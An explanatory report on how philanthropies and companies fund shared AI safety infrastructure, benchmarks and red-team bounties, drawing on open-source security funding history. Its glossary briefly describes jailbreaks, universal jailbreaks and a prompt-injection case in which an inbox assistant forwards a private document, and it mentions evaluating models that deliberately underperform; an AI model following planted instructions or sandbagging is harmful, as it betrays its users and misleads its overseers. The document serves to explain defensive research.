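# Philanthropic Funding of Shared Infrastructure and Red-Team Bounties for AI Systems

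## What are shared infrastructure and red-team bounties, and why would a philanthropy pay for them?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, shared infrastructure means the computing power, software, data, benchmarks and reporting channels that many research groups share. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different people compare models on the same terms. A red-team bounty is a payment offered to outsiders who can show that an AI model or product behaves harmfully. Charitable foundations fund some of the infrastructure. AI developers fund bounties on their own models, and charities occasionally fund bounties too. Both kinds of spending produce knowledge of how AI systems fail, much of which is useful to people who did not pay for it.

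### The terms

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers learn its weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. A company might hire a toxicologist to spend a week testing whether an unreleased model gives dangerous advice.

The toxicologist is trying to get past safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Examples include training that makes a chatbot decline to explain a poison, or a filter that blocks the answer before it reaches the user. Developers use several safeguards together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this practice as defence-in-depth, with some safeguards in training, some at deployment and some in monitoring afterwards, so that a single failure does less damage. Anyone who pays for successful attacks therefore has to decide whether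 getting past one safeguard is enough, or whether the attack must get past the whole product.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse a direct request for a poison recipe but provide it when the request is reworded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, describes a way to measure this. Testers ask a system a hazardous question plainly, then ask an altered version and check whether the system behaves worse. A model that answers the plain question is unsafe, but this doesn't count as a jailbreak because the question wasn't altered to get past its safeguards.

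A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats an AI system's safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. Someone who had one could use it to get the system to answer every question on a list of ten banned ones about pathogens.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an AI agent (a model that takes actions for its user) will read, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a user's inbox might forward a private document to a stranger because one of the emails contained an instruction to do so. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

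"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve systems for reporting AI faults, defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A hiring tool that marks down applicants with foreign names has a flaw even if its code runs exactly as written. The study uses "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident, and the choice between them mostly depends on whether the speaker trained in safety engineering or in computer security. The MLCommons benchmark instead uses "hazard" for a category of harm, such as violent crime. These inconsistent terms affect anyone trying to report a problem. Google, for example, defines four categories of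 prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and sends content violations to other channels.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of software faults that meet published rules. For example, a browser maker might pay a student who shows that one website can read passwords saved for another. A red-team bounty pays for reports of harmful behaviour by an AI system instead. It is a third-party bounty if someone other than the system's developer funds or runs it. A bounty's scope is the list of systems and kinds of fault it covers. Triage is the sorting of incoming reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and worthless. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules.

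### Ten laboratories and one benchmark

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard case. A published benchmark comes close, because running it does not use it up and anyone can download it.

Suppose that ten laboratories would each gain $30,000 from a benchmark that costs $100,000 to build. Together they would gain $300,000, which is $200,000 more than the cost. But no laboratory will build it alone, because it would spend $100,000 to gain $30,000. The table compares different arrangements for funding the benchmark, with payers splitting the cost equally.

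| Who pays | Each payer's net result | Each non-paying laboratory's net result | Net gain, everyone included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $0 | $0 |
| One laboratory | −$70,000 | +$30,000 | $200,000 |
| Four laboratories | +$5,000 | +$30,000 | $200,000 |
| All ten | +$20,000 | – | $200,000 |
| An outside donor | −$100,000 | +$30,000 | $200,000 |

Once somebody pays, the last column is the same whoever paid, so every laboratory does best when someone else pays. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the typical member of such a group reasons: if the others pay, the good arrives free, and if they do not, one more contribution will not produce it. When every laboratory reasons this way, there is no benchmark.

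A donor can close the gap because it doesn't need to get the money back. Spending $100,000 to produce $300,000 of benefit for other people is worthwhile if that benefit is the donor's aim. The donor may not need to pay the whole sum. If it pledges $75,000 on condition that the laboratories provide the other $25,000, any one of them would gain even by paying that remainder alone.

The table also shows that four laboratories could form a club without any charity, and each come out $5,000 ahead. An earlier version of *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a small part of a group may gain enough to pay for everybody, though its members are then tempted to free-ride on one another and are irritated that the others benefit without paying. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. If hundreds of university groups use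 a benchmark, they face the same difficulty in agreeing to fund it. A handful of large AI developers could probably agree more easily, so the difficulty of coordinating would be a weaker reason for a charity to step in.

People also free ride less than the basic theory predicts. According to the encyclopedia's entry on public goods, total contributions in laboratory games typically reach 40% to 60% of the best possible level, then fall as the game repeats. These results are only partly reassuring, because the players are typically students with small stakes, and because a benchmark, unlike the total in a game, is not produced in proportion to the money contributed.

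Suppose instead that one of the ten is a large developer that would gain $150,000 from the benchmark. It would build the benchmark itself for $100,000 and come out $50,000 ahead, and the other nine would use it for free. If a donor paid the $100,000 first, the only effect would be to save the developer that money, because the nine small laboratories gain $30,000 each either way.

This holds only if the developer would have published the benchmark. If it would have kept the benchmark in-house, the nine would have got nothing, and the donor's $100,000 buys them $270,000 of benefit. So a donor needs to ask whether a rich company would share the work as well as whether it would pay for it. Evidence from other fields suggests that outside money displaces only a small share of private money. For public radio, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites estimates that a government dollar reduces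 private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. But that figure is a poor guide here, because a radio station depends on many small donors and a benchmark may depend on one company with a large stake.

The public-goods argument does not cover everything called shared infrastructure. Computing time is a private good in the economist's sense, because an hour on a cluster can be used only once and the owner can exclude people from it. A donor can still have reason to buy it for researchers, but that reason has to be what they publish afterwards.

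### Grants and prizes

A funder pays a grant before the work is done, but pays a prize, such as a bounty, only for a result. A prize therefore shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the people doing the work.

A researcher might spend $10,000 worth of her time searching for a serious flaw, with a one-in-five chance of finding one. With a grant, the funder pays her the $10,000 whether or not she succeeds. With a prize, she is paid only if she succeeds, so she needs at least $50,000 to break even on average. With a prize of that size, the average cost of a found flaw is $50,000 under both arrangements, but the researcher bears the risk of failure instead of the funder. A foundation with hundreds of grants can absorb the failures, but a student with rent to pay cannot, so she will want a larger prize or will stay away. If the rules pay only the first person to report a flaw, each rival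 also lowers her chance of being paid.

A funder offering a prize does not need to know in advance who is capable, only to recognise success, which is why prizes and grants have drifted towards different uses. An expert can often check fairly quickly whether a model gave a forbidden answer, while the worth of a new benchmark or institute may take years to show. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026 by Coefficient Giving, the large funder that called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, describes a pure grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and it bears the loss if they do not come.

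### Who pays

Four sorts of payer put money into this work, and they want different things from it.

Independent foundations answer to their donors, and no AI developer controls them, though a donor may own shares in an AI company. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest in AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an informal 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Smaller donors often give through a pooled fund, which combines money from several donors and uses a single process to choose recipients.

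A foundation can also be tied to a developer. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the value of the company whose models its grantees may want to criticise. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models.

Developers pay for red teaming and bounties on their own systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run a reporting channel that covers only their own products. Governments fund resources that anyone may use. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine-learning systems, which is among the purest public goods in this field. The American cybersecurity agency CISA takes incident reports about any company's system.

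Only some of the funding for shared infrastructure and red-team bounties is philanthropic. Philanthropic money is money that someone gives voluntarily for other people's benefit, without a product to improve. Grants from independent foundations meet this definition. Government funding doesn't, because taxes aren't voluntary. Neither do the bounties a developer pays outsiders for finding flaws in its own chatbot, because the developer gets a better product in return, however much it pays. A foundation with a stake in a developer is harder to classify, because it could gain from improvements to the developer's product.

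### The argument for charity, and the obvious objection

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) gives four reasons why other donors should join it in funding the field. First, Good Ventures declines some promising opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Second, many grantees need several donors. A policy group's backers affect how people hear it, and many grantees want only a minority of their budget from any single source, so an outside dollar can unlock roughly a dollar from Good Ventures. Third, a field with one dominant funder inherits that funder's blind spots, and Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that progress in AI had raised the value of technical safety work. Fourth, total philanthropic spending on AI safety and security is small. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic spending on climate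 in 2023, roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times the 2024 total for AI safety and security. It concludes that it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal ones.

That multiple deserves some caution because it is the funder's belief, the post gives no calculation for it, and Coefficient Giving advises the donors it is addressing. The fourth reason is also weaker now. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, against $168 million in 2024, and its May 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes tens of billions of dollars held up because very few people can vet proposals. One commenter there found this hard to reconcile with the fact that he could name several organisations that would use another $10 million well. Part of the reply from Coefficient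 Giving's side was that such groups are looking for money from other funders, so the second reason holds up better than the fourth.

Most of this is an argument for a second philanthropist once there is a first, and it doesn't explain why the money should be philanthropic at all. The post gives a reason when it discusses Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI trends. It says in passing that there is often "little commercial incentive" to produce such data for the public. The ten laboratories face the same problem, and this is the part of the case that bears directly on shared infrastructure.

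One objection is that profitable companies should pay to test their own products, as carmakers pay for crash tests. Coefficient Giving itself cites "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies" as a reason to hurry, so lack of money is no excuse. Companies may still test too little, because part of the harm from a dangerous model falls on strangers, and a company that counts only its own losses will ignore that part. But this is at least as good an argument for making the company pay, through liability or regulation, as for having a donor pay instead. A donor who funds the testing in the meantime may get it done sooner, but also spares the company the expense.

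A charity that proposes to fund a bounty on a single company's product should probably explain why the company shouldn't pay for it instead. It could answer that the company would not have run the bounty, or would not have published the results. The objection is much weaker for infrastructure that belongs to no particular company. Some flaws affect many developers' models, and Longpre and colleagues point out that whoever finds one must now report it to each developer separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. A common reporting channel would serve all the developers, so each has a reason to let another pay for it.

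## What did charitable funding of open-source software security show?

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change for free, so it is close to a public good. Since 2013, donors have funded its security through grants to the people who maintain it and bounties for finding faults in it. This is the closest precedent for what philanthropies now do in AI safety, but it is only partly a precedent for charity, because most of the money came from technology companies that use the software.

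### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a software flaw made public in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a code library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. More than half of the world's web servers relied on OpenSSL, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations.

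Google, Amazon and Facebook may have given OpenSSL so little support because few people there had noticed how much they depended on it. This explanation is likelier than free riding, because each company could have paid for a few programmers and come out ahead even if nobody else contributed, like the large developer that gains $150,000 from a $100,000 benchmark. An OpenSSL representative similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that most technology companies know they use open-source software, but that it is less clear whether they know which projects their products need.

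Seventeen days after the flaw became public, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit consortium that supports open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Twelve companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.6 million in all. Five more had joined by the end of May, when Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported the new total. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants, which went to OpenSSL and two other widely used projects. OpenSSL got money for two full-time developers, and a separate group got a grant to audit OpenSSL's code. The member companies sat on the committee that chose the projects. The initiative's visible link to organised philanthropy was an adviser from the MacArthur Foundation.

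In *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014), the Linux Foundation promised to replace appeals after a crisis with reviews that would find needy projects in advance. Finding them in advance proved hard. In November 2021 a researcher reported a severe flaw in Log4j that had been there since 2013. A small group of volunteers maintained this logging tool, which Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all built into their software. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, by Ellis and Bollampalli, quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's description of Log4j as one of thousands of unheralded but critically important services. No committee can review thousands of projects closely, so some important ones will probably go without money until they fail.

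In 2016, between these two crises, the Ford Foundation published *Roads and Bridges*, in which the writer Nadia Eghbal compared open-source code to physical infrastructure that everybody uses and somebody has to maintain. She later sorted projects by their numbers of contributors and users, and called those with a handful of contributors and a great many passive users "stadiums". Log4j fits that description, and so might a popular AI benchmark maintained by two graduate students.

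### A bounty on software that nobody sells

Companies usually offer bounties on their own products, but nobody sells OpenSSL. The Internet Bug Bounty offered bounties on it from a pooled fund. The programme started in November 2013, five months before Heartbleed, and its first sponsors were Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations.

In July 2017 Facebook, GitHub and the Ford Foundation, the only charity of the three, each gave $100,000 to the Internet Bug Bounty. According to HTML Goodies' *Internet Bug Bounty Project Raises $300,000* (2017), all donated money went to the people who reported flaws. A volunteer panel from the security community set the rules and the bounty amounts. GitHub's *Helping secure FOSS and the internet* (2017) reported that the program had so far paid $616,350 for more than 625 valid flaws, or a little under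 $1,000 each. At that average, Ford's gift would pay for about a hundred more.

HackerOne took over the programme in 2021 and began letting companies that already ran bounties on its platform commit between 1% and 10% of their own bounty spending to the pool (HackerOne, 2021). The fund would give 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. HackerOne said it split the rewards because maintainers volunteer to help fix the flaws that other people find.

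| Project and severity | Companies sharing the cost | Each pays | Finder gets | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, critical | 50 | $500 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| OpenSSL, low | 50 | $15 | $600 | $150 |
| Rails, critical | 10 | $500 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| An invented small library, high | 5 | $150 | $600 | $150 |

Under this scheme, the reward depends on how many companies have signed up to share the cost of a project. Reporting a critical flaw in OpenSSL earns five times as much as reporting one in Rails, a framework for building websites, because five times as many companies are paying. This is sensible if companies know what they depend on, but HackerOne also estimated that the average application contains 528 open-source components, and a company is unlikely to have a list of them. An obscure library used in thousands of products could therefore carry a very small bounty because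 companies don't realize they depend on it, which is also why OpenSSL once had almost no donations.

Someone who found a flaw first reported it to the project's maintainers. The maintainers checked the report, wrote a fix and published a notice, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The fund would pay only after these steps, according to the copy of its policy on FireBounty. HackerOne did not triage the reports, so the projects did that work.

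These rules protected the donors, who paid only for real flaws that somebody had already fixed. Maintainers had to read every report but received a share only when one was valid. In a recent twelve-month period, OpenSSL received a little over 400 reports, of which 43 led to a published CVE. At the prices in the table, the project would have earned about $16 for every report it read if all 43 flaws had been low-severity. It would have earned more than $500 per report if all had been critical, but critical flaws are rare.

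Many maintainers still liked the arrangement. Ellis and Bollampalli interviewed some of them in the summer of 2024. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a tool for moving data across the internet, told them that the bounty had turned up more flaws than curl's past security audits, at a far lower cost. He had adopted the bounty after a contributor said he would stop looking for bugs in curl and turn to projects that paid. People at Django and Rust, two other projects in the programme, also thought bounties attracted contributors. Ellis and Bollampalli still recommended "Bounty Last, not First", because a bounty adds work that a project without enough maintainers cannot handle.

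### Why the payments stopped

curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026, less than two years after Stenberg praised it. The project's notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reproduces, blamed the money itself, saying that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. Language models had made it cheap to write a report that looked plausible, while checking one still took an expert's time. curl went on accepting reports without paying for them.

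Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports written with AI's help that had led to corrections in curl, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But the cash reward also attracted bad reports, and the maintainers had to read them to tell them apart from the good ones.

Other programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that most were false or low-quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty payments in April. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bounty on 1 October and will reassess the programme in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Google has paid security staff,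 so the shortage of volunteers cannot fully explain these problems.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions at the end of March 2026, having paid out more than $1.5 million. HackerOne's explanation was quite different from curl's. Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* quotes HackerOne's statement that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted" because AI was helping researchers find more flaws, faster. On this account, the programme had too many good reports for the people available to fix the flaws, so filtering out every fake report would not have solved the problem.

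The evidence from later in 2026 mostly supports HackerOne. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, says that maintainers now face an influx of relevant findings as well as poor ones. He dates the change to the spring, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Linus Torvalds complained in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's inbox went from about nine messages a month in 2025 to as many as 70. Across all software, the CVE catalogue had 88,601 new entries for 2026 by 29 October, more than double the count on the same date a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's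 *Handling Your First GHSA*.

When the pooled fund stopped, some projects had nothing to replace it with. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, ended its rewards because it is a volunteer project with no budget for them. According to Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties*, the project would still accept and triage reports, but without paying the people who submit them.

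### Paying people to fix things

Donors have since moved towards paying for engineers, mainly through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. That month the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

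It is doubtful whether this funding counts as philanthropy. The donors depend on open-source code, and several of them sell the models that produce the reports. For those companies, the money is partly a contribution towards dealing with the work their own products create for volunteers. An Amazon executive came close to acknowledging this in the announcement, saying that the models creating the challenges could also help to solve them. The OpenSSL representative would prefer companies to treat such support as part of keeping their own systems running, not as philanthropy.

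Since May 2026 Alpha-Omega has used some of its money to place security engineers inside open-source projects. They check findings before maintainers see them, help write fixes and deal with emergencies. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* counts 26 engineers across 11 groups of projects and estimates that they will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly eleven a week for each engineer. Alpha-Omega extrapolated the total from short surveys, and nobody has audited it. The total also includes findings that are checked but not fixed, so it does not show how many flaws the money has removed.

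The results at Drupal, a system for building websites, are easier to interpret. According to Alpha-Omega, Drupal issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years combined. Funded engineers helped its volunteer security team with the work. Some of the increase must come from AI tools finding more flaws, but each advisory means that somebody dealt with a flaw.

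Money may not be enough if there are too few people to hire. "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", the Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in the March announcement, although he thought OpenSSF had the resources to help. Akrites, a coalition that the Linux Foundation launched in June, requires each member to lend between one and ten engineers as well as contribute money. Robinson, its technical head, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026) that it had already received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. A central team can remove the duplicates once, so that separate projects don't each have to check for them.

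Another approach is to make whoever runs the AI tool check its findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Under the old bounty rules, maintainers might have had to read all the raw findings.

Donors found it much easier to pay for finding vulnerabilities than for fixing them. They can pay a set price for each discovery, but fixes need people who know the code and will stay with the project, which usually means paying salaries. It is hard to say how much more a fix costs, because volunteers did so much of the work unpaid. HackerOne's 20% share recognised their work, but a share of the finder's reward may not reflect how long the fix takes.

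### Where AI models differ

A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code that a maintainer who understands it can rewrite, but a jailbreak usually can't be traced to particular lines. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but a reworded version of the same attack may still work. The Internet Bug Bounty's rule of paying only after a fix would therefore leave many people who find flaws in AI models waiting indefinitely for payment. A red-team bounty more or less has to pay people for demonstrating a flaw, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

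Outsiders also cannot repair a closed model. A foundation can pay an engineer to fix Drupal because anyone may change Drupal's code, but only OpenAI can retrain or filter OpenAI's models. A charity that concludes from the open-source record that it should fund repairs can apply that conclusion more directly to open-source evaluation software, which needs maintainers like any other code.

In other respects a closed model is the easier case. Its developer can afford to pay for triage, so volunteers need not handle a large number of reports. It can also change the model for all users at once. When the Log4j volunteers released their fix, nobody had a list of the products that contained the tool, and each product needed its own update. Models whose weights anyone can download are more like Log4j, since the developer may publish a safer version but cannot replace the copies people already have.

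## Through which channels does philanthropic money reach AI safety work?

Donors to open-source security chose mainly between paying for each flaw found and paying salaries. Donors to AI safety also use open calls, pooled funds, very large single grants and free access to a company's models. For a small team maintaining a benchmark, the funding channel determines whom it must convince, how long it waits for an answer and whether it can still pay its staff in two years.

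### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field, about twice as much as in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million. Spending on the work rises more slowly than commitments, because a commitment counts in full in the year the funder makes it. A recent $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year. Some of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 will also pay for work in later years.

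Other foundations give much less. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, which averages $20 million a year across all three fields. Much larger sums may follow, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that they depend on AI companies' stock-market listings.

Recipients often draw on several of these sources at once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's main supporters.

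### Open calls

In an open call, a funder publishes a list of topics and invites anyone to apply. Coefficient Giving ran two in early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. The larger, a *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety research, offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, including several on ways of making models fail, such as new techniques for finding jailbreaks, and one on benchmarks for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

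An applicant first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. If the answer was yes, the applicant wrote a full proposal with a budget, ideally within six weeks, and could expect a decision about two months after that. For small grants, the only other step was a short video call. Requests for research expenses alone, such as computing time or access to commercial models, could go faster.

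Open Philanthropy's staff chose the topics with help from technical advisers and made the funding decisions. They acknowledged that the list of topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A funder can hardly judge proposals that none of its staff understand, but this bias gave good ideas in unfamiliar areas a worse chance.

The call also capped overhead, the share of a grant that an institution keeps for buildings, accounting and other common costs, at 10% of a project's direct costs. Many American research universities charge the federal government 50% or more. On a project with $500,000 of direct costs, the cap allows $50,000 for overhead, compared with $250,000 at a 50% rate. This puts more of the donor's money into research, but any overhead above the cap has to be paid from other funds. For universities that waive overhead on gifts, Open Philanthropy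 offered to avoid the problem by structuring the grant as a gift.

The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, covered three topics. One was harder tests of whether AI agents can do dangerous things, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack. Another was the science of evaluation, including how to tell when a model has deliberately underperformed. The third, and the closest to shared infrastructure, was access for outside evaluators and the software they use. Open Philanthropy wanted people to build on Inspect, free software for running evaluations, made by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Suggested projects included moving existing tests onto Inspect and building realistic sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can act without touching real systems.

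An earlier call, in November 2023, was for benchmarks for AI agents, and its results are easier to see. The benchmarks it funded include Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. The British and American governments' AI institutes used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is good evidence that the grants met a need, although someone else might have built similar tests. LAB-Bench soon became less useful, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released about a year after the call already matched or beat humans in two of the five categories that Open Philanthropy cites. A one-time grant for a benchmark may therefore pay for only a year or two of useful measurement.

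Both 2025 calls have closed. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. It still wants to hear from people it doesn't know, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find potential founders of ambitious new AI safety organisations. But someone who plans to maintain an existing tool isn't an obvious candidate.

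### Pooled funds

A pooled fund saves its applicants from approaching every donor separately, and lets small donors share one set of expert reviewers. The AI Safety Fund, which began making grants in 2024, has more than $10 million. Its donors are four AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An organisation called Meridian Prime administers the money independently of the developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The most recent call for proposals, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, closed in January 2025.

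That is a small sum for four such companies. Coefficient Giving committed more than that a day, on average, in August 2026. The fund has also moved slowly since its last call, which makes it hard to plan around.

The Alignment Project is larger and includes governments. The UK AI Security Institute set it up to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put its funding at over £15 million that July. By 20 February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute puts the first round at over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each on average. Those awards came nearly seven months after the launch. A second round was due to open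 in summer 2026, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the pool. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money does not "influence the existing process" of selection. This is plausible because the institute selects the projects and another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get computing time and expert advice.

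The institute's own Challenge Fund, which uses public money, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This matters a great deal to small groups. A university can easily pay a researcher for a month and claim the money back, but two people who maintain evaluation software at home may not be able to. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

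### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, uses a calculation to settle disagreements among its advisers, whereas most funders discuss them and then somebody decides. In each round, several recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good the first dollars to each applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit would fall as the applicant received more. They then discuss and revise their estimates. The donors make similar estimates about the recommenders to settle how much money each should direct. A program then calculates the grants, which the donors can adjust.

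Suppose a donor gives two recommenders, Ana and Ben, $200,000 each to direct. Three applicants can each use up to $200,000. The table shows how the recommenders score each $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana: first $100,000 | Ana: second $100,000 | Ben: first $100,000 | Ben: second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark team | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Computing cluster | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Software maintainers | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

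In a simplified version of the calculation, the recommenders take turns sending $100,000 wherever their own score is highest, after accounting for what everyone has already given.

1. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the benchmark team, which she scores at 10.
2. Ben's first $100,000 goes to the maintainers, at 6. The benchmark team already has $100,000, so he values another $100,000 for it at only 3.
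3. Ana's second $100,000 goes to the cluster, because its first $100,000 (9) is worth more to her than the benchmark team's second (8).
4. Ben's second $100,000 goes to the maintainers again, at 5.

The maintainers receive $200,000, and the benchmark team and the cluster receive $100,000 each. If the fund had averaged the two people's scores, those two applicants would have received $200,000 each and the maintainers nothing. Ben's scores are lower than Ana's overall, but this doesn't reduce his influence, because the program compares his scores only with one another.

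An applicant can therefore succeed with one strong supporter even if everyone else is indifferent. This helps unfashionable work, which often includes maintenance. It also means that half the money in the example went to a project Ana thought was worthless, and she may have been right. Ben would have had to answer her objection if they had been on a committee that had to agree.

The method also gives recommenders a reason to understate their enthusiasm. If Ben expects Ana to fund the benchmark team anyway, he can score it low and save his share for something she would not fund. This is the free-rider problem again, on a small scale. Discussion among the recommenders and the donors' final adjustments presumably limit it, since someone is likely to question an implausibly low score.

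### Very large single grants

In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field in 2024, and four times the planned budget of the 2025 call on technical research.

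Resolution's grant consists of a $108 million base and up to $52 million more that depends on a combination of how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. This is a sensible way to fund a new organisation, because the main doubt about a team that doesn't exist yet is whether good people will join it. If they don't, Coefficient Giving keeps up to $52 million for something else. The condition also carries little risk of biasing the research, because it doesn't reward the team for a particular result. Resolution says it would also regard evidence that alignment is hard as a useful outcome.

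The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. A stranger who asked for $50,000 through the 2025 call might easily have waited longer. The process was quick partly because Coefficient Giving has simplified its procedures since that call, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It probably also helped that the funder already knew Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, and his judgement, because he had commented on drafts of the 2025 call on capability evaluations. It's reasonable for a funder to move quickly with people whose work it knows, but newcomers don't get the same speed.

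Resolution is the largest of several such grants. Coefficient Giving says most of its grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

Such grants also risk making the recipient dependent on one funder. Resolution will start with a single funder, although it hopes to find others once it has results. An organisation that hires dozens of people on one donor's money would struggle to replace that donor, and may start guessing what it wants. Coefficient Giving itself argued in 2025 that grantees do better with several backers.

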